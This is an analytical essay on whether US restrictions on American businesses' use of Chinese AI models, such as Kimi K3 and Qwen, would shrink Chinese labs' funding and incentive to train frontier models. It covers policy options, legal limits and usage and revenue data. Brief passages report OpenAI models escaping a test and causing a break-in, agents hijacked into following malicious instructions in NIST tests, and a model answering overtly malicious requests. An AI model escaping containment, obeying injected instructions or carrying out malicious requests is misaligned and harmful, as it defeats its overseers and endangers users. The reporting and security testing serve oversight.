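# Would barring American businesses from Chinese AI models weaken Chinese labs' incentive to train frontier models?

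## The argument and its background

US officials have considered measures to discourage or bar American businesses from using Chinese AI models. Their reasons mostly concern security and intellectual property. Another argument is that American customers help pay for Chinese AI development, so a Chinese company that loses them will have less money to train its next model and less to gain from training it. These proposals are separate from export controls, the American rules on which chips and chipmaking tools Chinese companies may buy.

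### Chinese labs and what they sell

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. A lab is a company, or a division of one, that trains frontier models or models close behind them.

Five of the main Chinese labs are independent companies. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes the Kimi models. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, makes the GLM models. It has looked for foreign customers largely in the countries of China's Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In *Part II: How to understand China's LLMs as a business*, aiproem thinks OpenAI and Google are unlikely to court that market. MiniMax is known for models that handle images, sound and video as well as text. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, and became famous abroad in January 2025 with its model R1. StepFun, a Shanghai startup, is less well known outside China.

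The other labs belong to large firms. Alibaba, the online retail and cloud computing group, trains the Qwen models. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, trains the models in its chatbot Doubao. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, and Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, also train their own models. These labs can draw on their parent companies' profits from advertising, games or phones, whereas a startup depends on customers and outside backers.

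A language model is essentially a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a lab adjusts during training until the model produces useful text. American labs generally keep the weights of their best models on private servers, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains, while many Chinese labs publish theirs. Anyone with enough hardware can download, run and alter these open-weight models, subject to the lab's licence.

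An American business can therefore use a Chinese model in three ways, two of which don't involve dealing with the Chinese lab. It can pay the lab for an API, which lets its software send requests to a model on someone else's machines. It can buy the same service from a host, another company that runs the open-weight model. Or it can download the weights and run the model itself. Many hosts are American, and Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that America's own lead in chips and cloud services gives Chinese models a platform to spread. The capture rate, the share of a customer's spending that reaches the lab, varies greatly between these routes.

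Training a model costs a fixed sum, however many people later use it. Inference, which means running the trained model to answer a request, costs money every time. Labs and hosts price it by the token, a unit of text roughly as long as a short word. Stratechery's *Who's Afraid of Chinese Models?* gives the example of a provider that spends 50 cents on inference for every dollar it earns. On $100 million of sales, it spends $50 million on inference, and only the rest can go towards research and training. A lab that loses a dollar of sales loses less than a dollar of training money, because it no longer pays to serve that customer.

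### Kimi K3 and the debate in Washington

In 2025 officials drafted several measures against Chinese models, but colleagues who feared harm to innovation blocked all of them, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026). The idea of restricting Chinese models came back as American businesses began switching to them. On 8 July 2026, *CNBC: The US wants to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI* (Cooper, 2026) reported that the government was unhappy that American companies were turning to Chinese models to save money.

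Moonshot released Kimi K3 eight days later, on 16 July, and published its weights on 27 July. With 2.8 trillion parameters, it was then the largest open-weight model, Caixin Global (2026) reported. It beat the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in blind tests of front-end (user-interface) coding. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) put its cost at roughly 40% lower. Moonshot said that K3 still trailed those two models overall, and the blogger thezvi, in *On Kimi K3*, guessed that it was about six months behind the best closed models. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, against $5 and $30 for Sol, but K3 reportedly needed many more tokens to finish the same job, so its price advantage was smaller than those rates suggest.

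American businesses were interested anyway. Fortune (2026) described startups and Fortune 500 companies "quietly plugging the models into their operations" to control their AI budgets. The next day, an Associated Press story in Fortune (2026) named the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase among the companies switching to Chinese models.

The US government responded within a week. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Fable. Chan, in written testimony to a House committee, defined distillation as the systematic use of a more advanced model's outputs to train a less capable one. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions were possible, as was use of the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations to which Americans may not supply goods and technology without a licence. Moonshot denied the accusation.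 Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* called the accusation technically weak, citing the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who thought Fable 5 had come out too late to have helped much. The White House continued to support open-weight models in general. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) suggested that distinguishing Chinese models from open-weight models in general could become the basis for action against Chinese companies alone.

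Industry pushed back with an open letter on 24 July, led by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. Twenty-five organisations signed it at first, and 132 had signed by the following Tuesday, including Amazon, Google and OpenAI. The letter, published by Microsoft (2026), accepts that developers lose control of weights once they release them, but rejects prohibition as the answer. Beijing called the American threats "technological bullying", the German broadcaster DW reported. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that K3 had compressed a year of unresolved policy debate into "a single news cycle".

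### The chain from restriction to training

Few, if any, supporters of restriction have made the full economic argument in this debate. Its parts appear separately, mostly in writing on other subjects.

The premise that sales pay for training comes from discussions of American labs. Stratechery describes a period when those labs had to "maximize inference revenue to help fund the next training run", although it expects that pressure to ease as inference outgrows training. Brookings says American companies have bet that fees will recoup the cost of data centres and ever larger models, and that cheap Chinese models now threaten that bet. Lohn (2026), testifying to a congressional commission on China, likewise said that low-cost Chinese models undercut the market for American AI services. By this reasoning, if losing fees would hurt OpenAI's next model, it should hurt Moonshot's too. But the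 two cases may differ, because Lohn also sees American companies racing for capability and Chinese companies racing "to maximize reach", and a lab that cares more about reach than income has less reason to stop training when income falls.

An article in Lawfare uses the language of subsidy about a different trade, the sale of training data to Chinese labs. The six largest Chinese labs reportedly spend more than $500 million a year with American companies that produce this data, and the article concludes that these companies "should not be subsidizing Chinese AI progress". In that trade the labs pay Americans for a scarce input, whereas the argument about model use concerns Americans paying the labs. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also wants to use commerce to slow Chinese AI, but by threatening to throttle trade so that China joins a mutual agreement on the pace of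 development.

Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* comes closest to this argument in aim. It favours restrictions on Chinese models and ends with the question of whether the government will "make the next Chinese model harder to build". It proposes to do so through tighter chip controls and sanctions for distillation, and does not argue that lost American sales would help. The omission does not refute the revenue argument, but it suggests that the argument has had little influence so far, even on an advocate of the same result.

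Put together, the parts make a chain:

1. A restriction cuts American businesses' use of Chinese models.
2. Less use cuts the labs' income.
3. The labs cannot replace that income from other customers, investors, parent companies or the state.
4. They therefore spend less on training.

The argument is strongest for a startup that has no rich parent company and sells through its own API to American companies whose AI bills are large and growing. It is stronger still if future customers are counted. Zixuan Li, Z.ai's director of product, said in late 2025 that "it is necessary to be open right now for people to use our models", which Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reads as a strategy for winning acceptance overseas. On that reading, free downloads are a step towards paid contracts, and a restriction would cost the lab more than its current American sales suggest.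 Stratechery points out that whoever runs inference also collects data that helps to improve the next model. A lab that lost American API customers would therefore lose some of that data too.

A little arithmetic shows how much the chain demands. Let S be what American businesses spend on a lab's models in a year, b the share of it that a restriction stops, and c the capture rate on that share. Let m be the fraction of the captured money left after serving costs, r the fraction of the loss that the lab makes good from other sources, and t the fraction of the remaining shortfall that it takes out of training instead of, say, marketing. Then:

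cut in training = S × b × c × m × (1 − r) × t

An example with invented numbers shows how the effect is calculated. American businesses spend $100 million on a Chinese lab's models, and the restriction stops 80% of that spending. Half of the stopped spending would have reached the lab, so the lab loses $40 million in revenue. Serving those customers would have cost half of that, so the lab is $20 million short. If it replaces half of the shortfall and takes 60% of the rest out of training, its training budget falls by $6 million. The terms multiply, so the whole effect is negligible if any one of them is near zero.

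Chinese labs might replace lost American customers with others. Within days of K3's release, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it lacked the compute (chips and time on them) to serve everyone who wanted the model. A lab with that shortage can give an American customer's share of its machines to another customer who is waiting, and lose only the difference in what they pay. aiproem makes the broader point that inference capacity limits Chinese labs' API revenue. But the shortage may ease, and then losing customers would leave machines idle.

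### The funding effect and the return effect

"Incentive" covers two effects here. The funding effect is the change in training caused by a lab having less money to spend. The return effect is the change in training caused by the lab's founder or an investor expecting to earn less from the finished model.

Suppose a training run costs $100 million, and the lab expects the model to earn $30 million from American businesses and $90 million from other customers, after serving costs. The run would make a profit of $20 million. Without the American businesses it would lose $10 million, and a lab that cares only about profit would drop it, even if it had the cash to pay for it. If the lab expected $150 million from the other customers, it would go ahead with or without the American businesses. Losing them might still lead it to choose a smaller model, because each extra dollar spent on training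 would earn its return from fewer buyers.

A ban could weaken a lab's incentive to train without shrinking its budget, or the reverse. Alibaba could lose every American customer and still have ample cash for Qwen, so any damage would have to come from lower expectations of what Qwen will earn. Similarly, a startup that has just raised a large round but sells little in America would keep its present budget but have worse prospects. A lab that pays this year's bills with American income but trains its next model mainly for Chinese customers, or for prestige, would have a smaller budget but would still have its reasons to train.

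Investors put in less money if they expect a smaller market, so a lab with worse prospects also has less funding. This matters more for a company about to sell shares to the public. After K3's success, Moonshot told its investors that it planned to list in Hong Kong within six months, according to a Bloomberg report that thezvi relays.

The return effect has already come up in the American debate, again applied to American companies. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, argued after K3's release that open-weight models "deter further AI capex" (investment in data centres and chips), and thezvi agreed that they reduce the financial reward for innovation. But Ball also thought that Chinese labs publish their weights partly because "very few people would pay for sub-frontier models from China". If he is right, the labs never expected much revenue from American customers and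 would lose little from a ban. Moonshot's queue of would-be subscribers is some evidence against his view, at least for a model as good as K3.

### Other grounds for restriction

The Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, writes that proposals to bar Chinese models "arise for different reasons and with varying degrees of seriousness". The reasons matter because they call for different rules.

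Data security concerns apply mainly to the lab's own API, because a business that runs the weights on American machines sends no data to China. Hidden flaws, however, are in the weights themselves. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* cites a finding by the security firm CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 became up to 50% more likely to write code with severe vulnerabilities when a prompt touched on subjects the Chinese Communist Party considers sensitive. That would be a reason to restrict hosted and downloaded copies too, including copies that earn the lab nothing. The revenue argument gives a strong reason to stop payments to the lab, even for a model that testers have found harmless, but no reason to stop free downloads, except that they might lead to later sales.

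Protecting American firms is the rationale hardest to separate from the incentive argument, because one rule could serve both purposes. Uren expected the administration to list Chinese companies in order "to protect investment in American frontier AI models", and David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competition. A restriction could win customers for American labs without affecting Chinese training, if Chinese labs continued it with other money. Higher American revenue would therefore not show that the restriction had weakened Chinese labs' incentive to train frontier models. Some who want to slow Chinese labs see no use in the measure, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called American businesses' use of Chinese models "irrelevant" to his main concern.

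### What would count as success

The restriction would succeed most fully if a lab cancelled a training run or stopped training frontier models. A lab might instead train the same model later, or a smaller one on time. Identifying any of these effects requires a comparison with what the lab would have done without the restriction, which nobody can observe directly. A delay of a few weeks would be especially hard to detect because estimates of the gap to the frontier are so imprecise. In July, the UK's AI Security Institute put the spring's leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, depending on the measure.

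A restriction could also make one lab cut back without slowing China's progress overall. Three days after K3 appeared, Alibaba previewed Qwen3.8 Max, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that it ranked second only to Fable 5. If Alibaba's ranking is right, the best Chinese model would have arrived that same weekend even if Moonshot had cancelled K3 for lack of American income. To slow Chinese frontier development by much, a restriction would have to affect several labs at once, including those with rich parent companies.

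The weakest effect a ban could have is a change in how labs release their models. A lab that lost its American audience might stop publishing weights without training any less. Alibaba gave a small example in 2026. It went on training larger models while it withheld the weights of its leading ones for some months and then planned to publish those of Qwen3.8 Max. Stratechery suspects that a speech by Xi Jinping in favour of openness caused the reversal, while thezvi thinks that Alibaba's models were not good enough to compete as closed products.

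## The restrictions adopted and proposed, and which sales each would stop

By early December 2026, the main American restriction on Chinese models was a ban on DeepSeek in federal civilian agencies. Private businesses could still buy or download any Chinese model. Officials had discussed stronger measures and drafted some, but had put none into force. American rules on Chinese software come from numerous agencies and several legal authorities (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), so each proposal would bind different people and stop different sales.

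Whether a host has a contract with the lab matters a great deal in law. Some hosts have one, and Moonshot's licence for K3 requires most companies that resell the model to do so. Others download the weights and sell access without a contract.

### The DeepSeek ban, disclosure and advisories

The Department of Homeland Security dated its DeepSeek order 24 July 2026 but published it only on 20 October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). Civilian agencies must remove DeepSeek's products from their systems and may not buy more. The department objected that DeepSeek's servers are in China and that Chinese authorities could gain access to sensitive American data, according to the Associated Press's *DeepSeek fires back at U.S. federal agency ban* (Chan, 2026). The order's legal basis is probably the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain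 Security Act of 2018, which lets the department issue similar orders to civilian agencies.

The ban also covers products that other companies developed using DeepSeek. A software company that sells to both agencies and private customers must keep DeepSeek out of its product or maintain a separate version for the government, so some private use may end too. But DeepSeek's models are mostly free, so the direct loss of income is probably small. The order doesn't apply to any other lab, and as recently as September, Reuters found a government website using an Alibaba model to search proposed federal regulations.

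The Treasury and the White House science office have discussed a milder rule that would require businesses to state on their websites which Chinese models they use. Officials hope to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing, according to a Reuters story carried by ChinaTechNews, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would become a formal regulation, and it named no legal basis. The rule would apply however a company obtained the model, including by free download. It would stop a sale only if a company would rather drop the model than disclose using it.

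A security advisory is not binding, and an agency needs no new power to publish one. Axios reported that the National Security Agency and the White House cyber office considered an advisory on Chinese labs in 2025, but colleagues stopped it along with that year's other drafts. After K3, officials suggested warning letters from intelligence agencies and financial regulators, among other ideas, according to Just Security.

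Officials could cite tests by NIST, the government's standards agency. One measured how easily attackers could hijack AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks. Agents running the most secure DeepSeek model it tested were 12 times as likely as those running American models to follow malicious instructions. In a separate test, the DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. According to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*, these results apply only to the versions tested. A bank would find it hard to ignore even a non-binding letter from its regulator about these models, but a five-person startup might never see the letter.

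### Liability for hosts and the supply-chain rule

In 2025 the White House considered an executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for a breach. Axios, which reported the draft, did not say which statute it would have relied on. Almost no company could honestly guarantee the security of any large model, so the order would have nearly banned hosting Chinese ones.

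This is an odd way to reduce Chinese labs' income, because it would have left American businesses free to buy from the lab's own API. A customer who switched to that API from an American host that paid the lab nothing would have raised the lab's income. The order would have worked as intended only if most customers moved to an American model or ran the weights themselves.

The Commerce Department has a broader tool, the information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rule, which lets it block transactions with companies tied to a "foreign adversary" if it finds a risk to national security. The rule gets its legal authority from the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president restrict foreign dealings after declaring an emergency. Commerce has seldom used the rule, but did so in 2024 to stop the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from selling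 software to Americans.

Commerce drafted supply-chain rules against Chinese open-weight models and circulated them within the administration in the summer of 2025. Officials blocked those too, but Commerce still has the underlying power. It could forbid API purchases and contracts between Chinese labs and American hosts, because both are plainly transactions between an American company and a Chinese one. It is much less clear whether a free download is a transaction at all.

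### The Entity List and Treasury sanctions

The Entity List is part of export law and does not, by its terms, forbid Americans to buy from a listed company. Just Security calls it puzzling that officials would impose "export controls on imports", but a source told Axios that listing the labs would effectively cut off access for Americans without a licence. Both could be partly right. An American host that works closely with a lab may send it technical data or engineering fixes, which could require a licence, and a cautious legal department might end the whole relationship. A business that only downloads the weights sends the lab nothing that would need a licence.

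Z.ai's experience supports the narrower reading. Commerce put the company on the list in January 2025, under the name Zhipu. In July 2026 the American company Hugging Face still ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own hardware to investigate a break-in by OpenAI models that had escaped from a test.

Export law applies awkwardly to hosted models, even American ones. In June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export two of its models to any foreign person (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog called the export regulations "a strained fit" for that order. The regulations fit even less well when an American customer buys access to a Chinese model, because the service comes into the country rather than leaving it.

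By June 2026 an interagency panel had approved further listings, covering DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other Chinese firms, but the administration delayed them to avoid friction with Beijing, according to Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. As of mid-October, the government had still not listed any lab over the distillation allegations, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*.

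Treasury sanctions, which also rest on IEEPA, would be the most severe measure. They can forbid Americans to do any business with a named company. Bessent has tied them to a finding that a lab stole intellectual property through distillation. A sanctioned lab could not lawfully sell API access to an American business or collect fees from an American host. Its banks, suppliers and investors might also leave, so if the lab then trained less, it would be hard to tell how much of the decline came from losing American customers.

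Trade law offers two other routes, neither promising. The first, proposed in Just Security, is to take complaints of stolen technology to the International Trade Commission, which can exclude infringing goods from the country. But a federal appeals court held in *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015) that this power covers physical articles, not files sent over the internet. The second is to complain that Chinese labs sell below cost to drive out competitors. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) doubts that such a claim could succeed against free models, because a lab that gives its weights away has no obvious way to raise prices later and recover the loss.

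Congress could write a new law. Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, proposed a "Deterring American AI Model Theft Act", whose opening findings concern the unauthorised acquisition of American closed models. This complaint is about how Chinese labs train their models, so it would apply even to a lab with no American customers.

### Why downloaded weights are hard to reach in law

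IEEPA, the basis of both the supply-chain rule and Treasury sanctions, exempts the import and export of information from the president's control. Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official who specialises in export and transaction controls, has suggested that downloading an open model could count as an exempt transfer of "information" rather than a "service" that the government may control. He thinks it unclear whether the courts would allow a ban, according to Interconnected, a blog on technology and China. In 2020 a federal judge relied partly on the same exemption to block the first Trump administration's ban on TikTok downloads.

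The exemption limits the president but not Congress, which passed its own law against TikTok in 2024 that the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. A statute against Chinese weights would still have to satisfy the First Amendment's protection of speech, and Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it uncertain whether weights are speech. PolisPandit's *Banning What Beats Us* (2026) compares weights to encryption software, which the government treated as a munition until a federal court ruled in the 1990s that source code is protected speech. The comparison is imperfect because people write and read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers that nobody wrote and hardly anyone can interpret.

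A paid contract raises few of these questions. It names two parties, requires one to pay the other, and leaves records that an investigator can demand. Interconnected argues that Moonshot exposed itself to American law when it began to require contracts from hosts of K3: "With revenue comes regulability." This helps anyone trying to cut the labs' income, because the government has more legal power over sales that pay the lab than over free downloads.

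A ban on the weights themselves would also have to define a Chinese model. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat an American company running one on its own servers, an American startup's improved version, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Anysphere, which makes the AI coding tool Cursor, has already built its Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi. A ban covering only Kimi itself would be easy to get around, but extending it to every model derived from Kimi would also restrict products whose buyers may not know they are using a Chinese model.

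Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* suggests that downloadable weights could make an outright ban nearly impossible to enforce. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* also says that nobody can effectively ban digital products, "especially from bad actors". This is a strong objection to a ban meant to keep a model away from criminals, but a weaker one if the aim is to change what businesses do. A listed company would be foolish to run a forbidden model in secret to save on its AI bill, because it has auditors, insurers and employees who might report it.

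### Deterrence without a ban

A company may stop using a Chinese model because it fears a ban, even if the ban is never adopted. Suppose the model saves it $1 million a year, an emergency move to another model would cost $4 million, and its managers see a 30% chance of a ban within the year. The expected cost of staying is $1.2 million, which is more than the model saves, so the company would do better to switch now. A startup that could switch for $50,000 would keep the model. The threat of a ban therefore has the most effect on large companies that have built a model into many systems, and on companies with government contracts to lose.

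One of Axios' sources described government policy in similar terms, calling it "slower and more durable" than a ban and citing procurement rules, Entity List threats and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models. Another described a campaign to draw attention to possible backdoors, along with encouragement for American open-weight models. If those American models were good enough, they could take customers from Chinese labs on every route, including free downloads. In July, Axios judged the American models "limited at best".

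Dean Ball of OpenAI gave the best-known statement of the idea after K3's release, when he wrote that he suspected the Trump administration would eventually realise that its best strategy was to "create significant regulatory risk around the use of open-source Chinese models". Readers disagreed about whether he was forecasting this or asking for it. it-daily's *Debate on Open-Weight Models* presented it as a call for regulation, which David Sacks rejected. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, also read it as a call for regulation, writing that Ball had "advocated" the approach. Truth on the Market treated it as a prediction but objected to the predicted policy, which it said would let the government practise protectionism without having to prove underpricing or injury.

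Ball's sentence is phrased as a forecast, but the word "realise" implies that he thought the strategy would serve the administration's aims, since people can only realise what is true. It doesn't show that he shared those aims. Interconnects describes him as personally supportive of open models, while noting that he now works for a company that competes with them. Whatever his own view, he is right that officials can create regulatory risk without winning a court case about weights.

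It is harder to tell whether official pressure has changed companies' behaviour. The Republican chairmen of two House committees opened an investigation in 2026 and wrote to Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash about their use of Chinese models. Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent, was still using Chinese models after the letter. It told Reuters in November that it relied "overwhelmingly" on American models and used a limited number of Chinese ones, all open-source and run through approved American providers. DoorDash's co-founder has said that the company uses Kimi for some internal tasks.

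In October, three months after the threats of sanctions began, Chinese models were also the three most used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. OpenRouter has customers worldwide, so this is weak evidence about American businesses, but it doesn't suggest that users broadly abandoned Chinese models. The DeepSeek order may yet have more influence, since experts quoted in The Star's *Washington’s DeepSeek ban may deter US firms from adopting Chinese AI models* (2026) expected it to affect how software firms and cloud providers choose models.

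Airbnb's answer also suggests that a nervous company might keep using a Chinese model but rent it from an American host instead of buying from the lab, since that is easier to defend before a committee. The lab would then lose some or all of its income from that customer, but the number of American businesses using Chinese AI would stay the same. Mild pressure could therefore reduce payments to labs more than it reduces use of their models.

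### The industry letters

American companies opposed restrictions in two letters in July. In an open letter led by Nvidia, companies argued that closed models are not inherently safer than open ones, since intruders can breach closed models, which can also fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They argued that concentrating the most advanced capabilities in a few closed systems would create single points of failure. CEPA reports that nearly 200 startups wrote separately to the administration, saying that smaller developers depend on Chinese open-weight models because they cannot afford frontier ones. Suhail Doshi of the startup Particle predicted that a ban would mean "hundreds of companies that instantly die".

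Most signatories have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, whoever trained it. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers that run models, and customers who use a free model have more to spend on renting them. The startups would face higher bills under a ban, although Doshi's prediction probably overstates the danger, because some firms could switch to American open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. OpenAI's signature is harder to explain by self-interest, since a ban would remove a cheaper rival. But OpenAI has also released open-weight models, and may have worried that rules against Chinese ones would spread to its own.

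Anthropic did not sign. It says it opposes a blanket ban on open-weight models but wants policies to stop Chinese companies from distilling American ones. Just Security regards this as an indirect way of eliminating Anthropic's main open-source competitors. It proposes instead that every sufficiently capable model, Chinese or American, should have to pass safety tests before entering the market. A Chinese lab that refused the tests would lose its American sales under that rule too.

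CEPA thought that the opponents of restriction seemed to be winning, and noted reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was considering ways to encourage American labs to release open models. No stronger rule against private businesses took effect in the following months. The table shows how each measure would affect sales if the government applied it to a lab.

| Measure and status | Lab's own API | Host with a contract with the lab | Host without a contract | Weights run in-house |
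|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek agency ban (in force) | Stops agency use, and use in products sold to agencies | Stops agency use, and use in products sold to agencies | Stops agency use, and use in products sold to agencies | Stops agency use, and use in products sold to agencies |
| Disclosure rule (under discussion) | Deters | Deters | Deters | Deters |
| Security advisory (blocked in 2025, since revived as an idea) | Deters | Deters | Deters | Deters |
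| Liability for hosts (blocked in 2025) | No effect, or more sales | Stops most | Stops most | No effect, unless the order covers companies hosting for themselves |
| ICTS supply-chain rule (draft blocked in 2025) | Stops | Stops | Legally doubtful | Legally doubtful |
| Entity List (threatened; Z.ai listed since 2025) | Deters | Deters, and may stop technical cooperation | Deters slightly | Little effect |
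| Treasury sanctions (threatened) | Stops | Stops | Legally doubtful | Legally doubtful |

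## How money from American businesses reaches the labs

American businesses use a great many tokens from Chinese models, pay little for each one, and probably pay most of that money to other American companies. The evidence on use and prices is fairly good, but the evidence on who gets paid is less complete because hosting companies and labs keep their contracts private.

### How much American businesses use Chinese models

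The most detailed figures come from the marketplace OpenRouter, which processed 210 trillion tokens in the week ending 22 November 2026. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reported that six of the nine most used models were Chinese. Those six processed 111 trillion tokens, or 53% of the total, while the three American models in the top nine processed 19 trillion.

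Those figures cover customers worldwide. *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*, a chart from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, gives a July figure for American companies alone. About 58% of the tokens they used on OpenRouter came from Chinese models, down from a brief peak of 63% at the start of the month. The share had tripled since mid-January, and DeepSeek's models had become the most popular.

OpenRouter is only a small part of the market, however. Its counts leave out the labs' own APIs, the big cloud platforms, consumer apps and anything a company runs on its own machines. *Blazing hot IPOs, an AI agent craze* (Gordon, 2026) reported an official figure, announced in March, of 140 trillion tokens a day for China alone. OpenRouter's total for the last full week of November was 250 trillion tokens, less than two days of Chinese use at that rate.

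The sums are modest too. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimated OpenRouter's annualised revenue in July at $140 million, and Sacra's *Chinese models drive OpenRouter growth* put its commission at roughly 5%. If both are right, customers worldwide were spending about $2.8 billion a year through it. These customers are also unusual, because people sign up to OpenRouter to switch easily between models and are probably more willing than a large bank to try a cheap Chinese one.

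Adoption looks much lower in company spending data. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and payment software, tracks what its business customers spend on AI. *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 6.1% of the businesses that bought any AI in July paid a platform that serves open-weight and Chinese models, up from 4.5% in January. The July figures for Anthropic and OpenAI were 43.5% and 39.7%. The 6.1% includes businesses that used those platforms only for American models, but it probably misses any that got Qwen through their Amazon or Microsoft bill. Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, wrote that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic.

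Airbnb uses Qwen and Cursor uses Kimi, and other well-known companies also rely on Chinese models for real work. In August Thomson Reuters announced Thomson-1, an in-house model derived from Qwen that took over document-review work previously done with Claude. The legal software firm Harvey trained its Tenet model on top of Kimi K3 and found that it beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Airbnb runs its Chinese models through American providers and Thomson Reuters built its own version, so neither has an obvious reason to pay Alibaba.

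### Why tokens, downloads and dollars differ

Chinese models' share of spending is far smaller than their share of tokens. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) found that open-weight models, many of them Chinese, processed 78% of the platform's tokens in the week of 23 November, up from 31% a year earlier. Yet closed models still received nearly three-quarters of the money. These figures imply that customers paid about ten times as much per token for closed models as for open-weight ones.

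The gap was even wider at Vercel, which runs a similar service for web developers. In June, open-weight models accounted for 29% of its tokens but less than 4% of spending, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. Anthropic had 32% of the tokens and 61% of the spending, so its customers paid at least 13 times as much per token as users of open-weight models.

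If the tenfold gap on OpenRouter also applied to American companies in July, the 58% of their tokens that went to Chinese models accounted for only about 12% of their spending there. An earlier study, which Liao cites in *China AI System #4*, found that American accounts made up 47% of OpenRouter's tokens. If they also made up 47% of the $2.8 billion, American customers were spending roughly $160 million a year on Chinese models through OpenRouter. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different months, and it leaves out purchases made elsewhere.

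List prices explain much of the gap. In August Z.ai priced GLM-5.3-Flash at $0.15 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens, about a thirtieth and a sixtieth of Sol's July prices. *Meet the American techies* (Chan and O'Brien, 2026) quotes Curt Meinhold, a technology executive in North Carolina, as saying a model is "good enough" if it costs him a handful of cents per million output tokens instead of $30 or more.

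AI agents widen the gap. An agent sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at every step, so it uses an enormous number of tokens, most of which the model has already processed. Hosts cache this text and charge very little to read it again. Moonshot's latest model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, costs $10 per million output tokens but only $0.20 per million cached input tokens. On OpenRouter, agents used 79% of November's tokens but accounted for 54% of spending. In early November, agent users paid an average of $0.12 per million tokens, compared with $0.41 for people typing their own requests.

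Growth in tokens is therefore a poor guide to growth in income. Between early January and late November, paid tokens on OpenRouter grew 52-fold, while spending grew 8.4-fold. If a lab's traffic grew as fast as the platform's, its sales could easily have grown only a sixth as much. Yicai Global reported that Chinese labs lead in traffic but struggle to earn money from it, partly because customers still often choose foreign models for high-value tasks.

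Downloads of a model's weights are an even worse guide to a lab's revenue. One copy might serve 10,000 employees or sit unused on a disk, and the lab earns nothing from the download either way. Downloads of a lab's phone app are a better guide, since some users go on to subscribe. The research firm Sensor Tower estimates that Americans downloaded the Kimi app around 86,000 times in the week after K3's release.

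### Buying from the lab

A business that uses the lab's own API or buys a subscription pays the lab directly, so the lab receives close to 100% of what the business spends. If the business goes through OpenRouter and OpenRouter sends the request to the lab, the lab receives about 95%. But OpenRouter often has several providers for the same model and may send the request to an American host instead, so we can't tell from a count of DeepSeek's tokens on OpenRouter how many tokens DeepSeek was paid for.

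Inference takes half of this money in Stratechery's example, but apparently much less at DeepSeek. Nolan relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek's API business had a gross margin of 82.9% in the first seven months of 2026, so serving customers took about 17 cents of each dollar.

Liao thinks only a minority of overseas users buy directly from Chinese labs. Large companies usually prefer to buy through a cloud provider they already use, because they get one bill and one set of security controls, and know whom to hold responsible if something goes wrong. Buying directly suits small firms that care mostly about price, or companies that already do business in Asia.

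Customers who want the newest model may have to buy it from the lab, at least for a short time. Moonshot sold K3 only through its own platform for the 11 days before it published the weights. It did the same with K3.1 Pro, releasing the model on 23 October and the weights in early November. Both times, Moonshot received the whole price of every request, although in July it had to turn new subscribers away. Gordon reported that Alibaba and Z.ai have also kept some recent models closed at first. This lengthens the period in which customers must pay the lab.

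### Buying from an American host

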